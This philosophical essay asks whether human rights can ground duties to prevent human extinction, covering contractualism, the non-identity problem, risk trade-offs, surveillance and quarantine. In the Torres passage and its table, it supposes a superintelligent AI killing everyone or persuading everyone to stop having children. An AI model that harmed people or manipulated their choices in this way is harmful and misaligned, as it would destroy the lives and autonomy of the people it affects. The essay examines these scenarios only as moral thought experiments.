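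By Shue's reasoning, protection from a deadly virus seems as basic as any right, because people must be alive to vote or speak. But a person's rights depend on her own survival and on a working society during her lifetime, and not obviously on whether anyone is alive in the year 3000. Shue's argument therefore supports protecting everyone alive today more clearly than it supports preserving humanity forever.

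The British philosopher David Wiggins thought, roughly, that a need is strong enough to create a claim when people whose society ignored it would have a good reason, one they could state openly, to stop cooperating with that society's rules. A family whose water a factory has poisoned would have such a reason, but a family hit by a meteorite that nobody saw coming would not.

Needs are only one proposed foundation for human rights. Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, mentions others, including dignity, universal interests and personhood. Liao (2014), in *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life*, appeals to what people need to pursue a good life. All of these accounts cover more than survival.

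### Where needs and rights come apart

**Fault.** If astronomers in 1800 had discovered a huge asteroid heading for Earth, everyone would have needed it to miss, but nobody would have had a duty to move it, because nobody could. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, points out that an asteroid cannot do wrong, though people might do wrong by failing to stop it. Governments now have telescopes and rockets, so Miller's point about cancer is relevant. People cannot claim a guarantee against asteroids, but they can reasonably claim that governments should look for them and learn how to deflect them. The need is the same as it would have been in 1800, but a right is now plausible because someone can act.

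An act can violate someone's rights and still leave everyone's needs met. If surgeons force a healthy man to give a kidney to a dying stranger, he will probably recover quickly and live a decent life. The stranger also survives, so more people have what they need. Miller still thinks the man had a right to refuse. The gap between rights and needs is wider when the needs are existential, because a government could read everyone's letters, cancel elections and imprison its critics for life while keeping everyone fed and healthy.

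**Consent.** A person can waive a right but not an existential need. A man who donates a kidney waives his right to keep surgeons from cutting into him, but he cannot waive his need for the remaining kidney. A waiver also covers only the person who gives it, so a virologist may accept the danger of working with smallpox for herself but not for her neighbors. A company that relied on consent to justify a technology that endangered everyone would need everyone to agree, and a single refusal would be enough to defeat its case.

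After a murder, a court can still provide a remedy by punishing the killer and compensating the victim's family. Extinction would leave no courts or families, so the right to life can protect people from it only in advance, for instance through inspections and court orders.

### Would extinction wrong anyone?

Killing everybody would violate human rights, since each victim would have a complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong for any other reason.

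Finneron-Burns answers with the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle because of what it would do to them or to someone else, but not merely because it would make the world worse.

This rules out two common reasons for thinking extinction wrong. One is that billions of happy people would never be born. Finneron-Burns replies that a person who is never created isn't there to bear the burden of not existing. The other is the loss of reason, culture and scientific progress. She thinks these matter because they matter to people, and nobody would be left to miss them.

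People who are alive when extinction approaches have much better objections. They could die early and in pain. They might also despair because, for example, a researcher has little reason to look for a cancer cure if there will be no patients. And they could object to losing control over their own bodies. Finneron-Burns thinks it would be wrong to sterilise everyone, even if the procedure were painless and nobody ever found out. But she thinks the end of humanity would wrong no one if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered, which she considers possible in theory but extremely unlikely.

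Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, places this answer among the "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. "Further-loss views" add the loss of everything that could have come afterwards. "Pro-extinctionists" think a world without people would be better than one with them, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. Torres applies these views to several ways in which an artificial superintelligence could end humanity, including two very different ones:

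| | The AI kills everyone violently | The AI persuades everyone, without coercion, to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers |
| Further-loss view | Terrible, and much worse because of the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist view | Terrible while it happens, but the empty world afterwards is an improvement | Good |

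Human rights fit best with the equivalence view, because the people with claims are those the AI kills or coerces. Torres, who mostly holds this view, stresses that it still gives very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe. People who knew that everyone was about to die could not even take comfort in the thought that life would go on elsewhere.

On a further-loss view, the deaths may be a small part of the tragedy. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. Torres also notes that if humanity means intelligent life that began on Earth, as Bostrom defines it, an AI that killed every human being could itself count as humanity, and "humanity" would survive. A human rights lawyer would count eight billion killings however humanity was defined.

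In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) try to give possible people a place within contractualism. They build on a late paper by Derek Parfit, who argued that existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. On this view, we benefit a girl by creating her if she will have a happy life. Beard and Kaczmarek think that if we could have created her and did not, we failed to do something that would have been good for her, and that this can count as a wrong.

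They also point out that it would surely be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, so what her life would be like matters before she exists. But this doesn't show that we owe happy people their existence. The suffering child would exist and could complain, whereas a happy child we never created could not.

One objection is that everyone who uses contraception would then wrong countless possible children. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims of possible people may be weaker than those of existing people. This answers the objection but makes their view less useful as an argument against extinction. Contractualists do not add up small claims to outweigh a large one, so a woman's claim to decide whether to have children would outweigh the weaker claim of each possible child, however many there were. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that their arguments would not force Finneron-Burns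 to change her mind.

Utilitarians do add up the value of future lives. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, observes that total utilitarianism could therefore require enormous sacrifices from everyone now alive so that the far future contained 10^40 happy people instead of 10^20. At the other extreme, Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a view on which extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who ever exists.

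Finneron-Burns takes a middle position. She thinks extinction could be bad, and worth regretting, without wronging anyone. This seems right, and it means that someone who cares about humanity's distant future needs a reason besides human rights. People already accept such reasons, for instance when they protect an ancient forest that has no rights.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Even for future people who will certainly exist, rights raise a puzzle that philosophers call the non-identity problem. Who a person is depends partly on the egg and sperm she came from. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Small events change when people conceive, and a large public policy also changes whom they meet and marry.

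Suppose a government in 2030 allows a profitable new industry that will poison a river 150 years later. The industry creates jobs, and the people who move to take them meet different partners and have different children than they otherwise would have. Nobody living in the region in 2180 would have existed if the government had banned the industry. One of them, Ana, is often ill from the water, but her life is worth living. She cannot say that the decision left her worse off, because she would not have existed without it.

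Finneron-Burns argues that Ana could still reasonably reject a principle that allowed the poisoning. The government did not know in 2030 that she in particular would be born, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it acted to give her life. Corey Katz agrees that contractualists should ignore who will exist when they decide what is permissible, but he denies that breaking the resulting principle necessarily wrongs the person affected. He thinks that depends on the reasons of the actual people involved, and Ana has an unusually good reason to be glad that the government chose as it did.

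A human rights lawyer could reply that Ana's right does not depend on a comparison with another life. Everyone who exists has a right to safe water, and the government knowingly ensured that whoever lived by the river would not have it. Ana might say she would gladly have waived the right in exchange for existing, but her neighbours might not, and the government could not have asked any of them.

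This reply works for a poisoned river but not for extinction, because after extinction there would be no Ana to hold the right. Legal claims for future generations have the same limit. The non-identity problem does not weaken the claims of people already alive, since a disaster that kills them leaves them worse off.

### Two dangerous projects

Even if we count only people now alive, protecting human rights and minimizing expected harm can lead to different priorities. Suppose two projects would bring similar benefits, and a government has enough inspectors to stop only one. Project A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Project B will certainly kill the 10,000 people in one valley.

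| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 8 billion | 10,000 |
| Chance that each of them dies | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expected deaths | 8,000,000 | 10,000 |

Judged by expected deaths, A is 800 times worse than B. But someone comparing individual complaints would ask who has the strongest objection. A woman in the valley can object that B will kill her, while anyone objecting to A can cite at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. Her complaint is stronger, and on a strict version of this view it makes no difference that eight billion people share the weaker one, so the government should stop B.

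That is hard to accept, because choosing B also leaves the woman and all her neighbours exposed to A. The result also depends on knowing who the victims will be. If B would kill 10,000 people chosen at random worldwide, each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 800,000, and everyone would have 800 times as much to fear from A. Some contractualists resist this change, because 10,000 people will still die and each will lose everything.

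The simplest of several possible answers for rights theorists is to ban both projects, since neither has the consent of the people it endangers. A government should do this if it can, and comparing expected harms should not keep it from looking for more inspectors. But this answer doesn't help when the government can stop only one project.

A better answer uses the contractualist idea that people accept or reject general principles rather than single acts. A principle that allows one project like A would allow others. After 700 of them, the chance that humanity had survived would be 0.999^700, or about 50 per cent. Seven hundred projects like B would kill seven million people, about 1 in 1,100 of the world's population. People who did not know whether they would live in one of the valleys would have much more reason to reject the principle that allowed A. However, the woman in the valley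 knows where she lives and may still object.

Other rights theorists let the number of people at risk override rights when the stakes are high enough. Miller says that rights can give way in extreme circumstances, and a real 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would surely qualify. The government should then stop A first. But the people in the valley would still have rights, so the government would owe them a warning and help to leave, which might save nearly all of them. An official who looked only at the 800-to-1 ratio might overlook evacuation.

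The answer also depends on the estimate of A's risk, whereas B's effects are known without a forecast. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in a million, A's expected deaths would fall to 8,000, fewer than B's, and the government would have let 10,000 people die because of a bad estimate.

### Surveillance in the name of survival

Miller observes that the demands created by basic needs in principle have no upper limit, because each need is considered without regard to the burden that meeting it would place on other people. The same is true of survival. If some measure reduces the chance of extinction even slightly, a government can say that humanity needs it.

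Bostrom's proposal for "freedom tags" shows how far this could go. As Cremer and Kemp note, he thought that in some cases worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology it was meant to control. A government could therefore demand to watch everyone before it had evidence of any danger.

Cremer and Kemp give examples of fear expanding state power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution, and it helped support the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The threat of nuclear war also served to justify giving the American president sole power to launch nuclear weapons, which allows one person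 to start such a war.

Some monitoring may still be justified. If people could order the DNA of smallpox by post, a state might violate the right to life by failing to check the orders. Human rights law would allow the checks if they worked and no milder measure would be enough. A camera in every kitchen would be much harder to justify, because checking DNA orders would stop the same attack with far less intrusion. Someone who considers only the reduction in risk might want both the checks and the cameras.

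### Rights against protection

People can also misuse rights to block a measure that others need. Suppose a man comes home carrying an engineered form of smallpox. He feels well and refuses to enter quarantine, citing his freedom of movement. If he stays out of quarantine, thousands of people may die.

Miller describes two ways to handle such conflicts. One is to define the right more narrowly, so that nobody had a right to travel while carrying a deadly disease. The other is to accept that the man has the right but let other people's rights override it. Both put him in quarantine, but the second better explains what the state then owes him. The state should feed him, replace his lost wages, let a court review his case and release him as soon as he is no longer contagious.

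Miller also asks why we may restrict movement to protect health but not for other important purposes, such as saving a unique ecosystem. One answer is that quarantine protects the rights of the people the man might infect. This standard is useful because officials have to show whose rights a restriction protects and how. "The survival of humanity" is too vague to meet it without a threat model that shows how the man's journey could lead to somebody's death.

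Companies can try the same tactic, but their case is weaker. An AI developer might refuse to let inspectors test a dangerous model because the tests would expose its trade secrets. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property but lets states control its use in the general interest. If the inspectors promised confidentiality, the developer would lose little. Its engineers' private messages deserve more protection, and the inspectors should need a specific reason to read them.

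The conflict is hardest when the person whose refusal puts others at risk has done nothing wrong. Suppose a virus is killing everyone, and the only immune woman refuses to give a blood sample that would lead to a cure. Miller's reasoning about kidneys suggests that nobody has a right to her blood. But these circumstances are as extreme as they get, and most people would probably take the sample, since a needle would do her very little harm compared with the loss of eight billion lives.

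It would be much worse to torture her until she agreed to help. Human rights law forbids torture even then, which someone who thinks only about survival will find absurd. But officials who claim that everyone will die unless they torture someone are far more likely to be mistaken or lying than right. A ban with no exceptions protects people from those officials, although in the imagined case it could lead to everyone's death.
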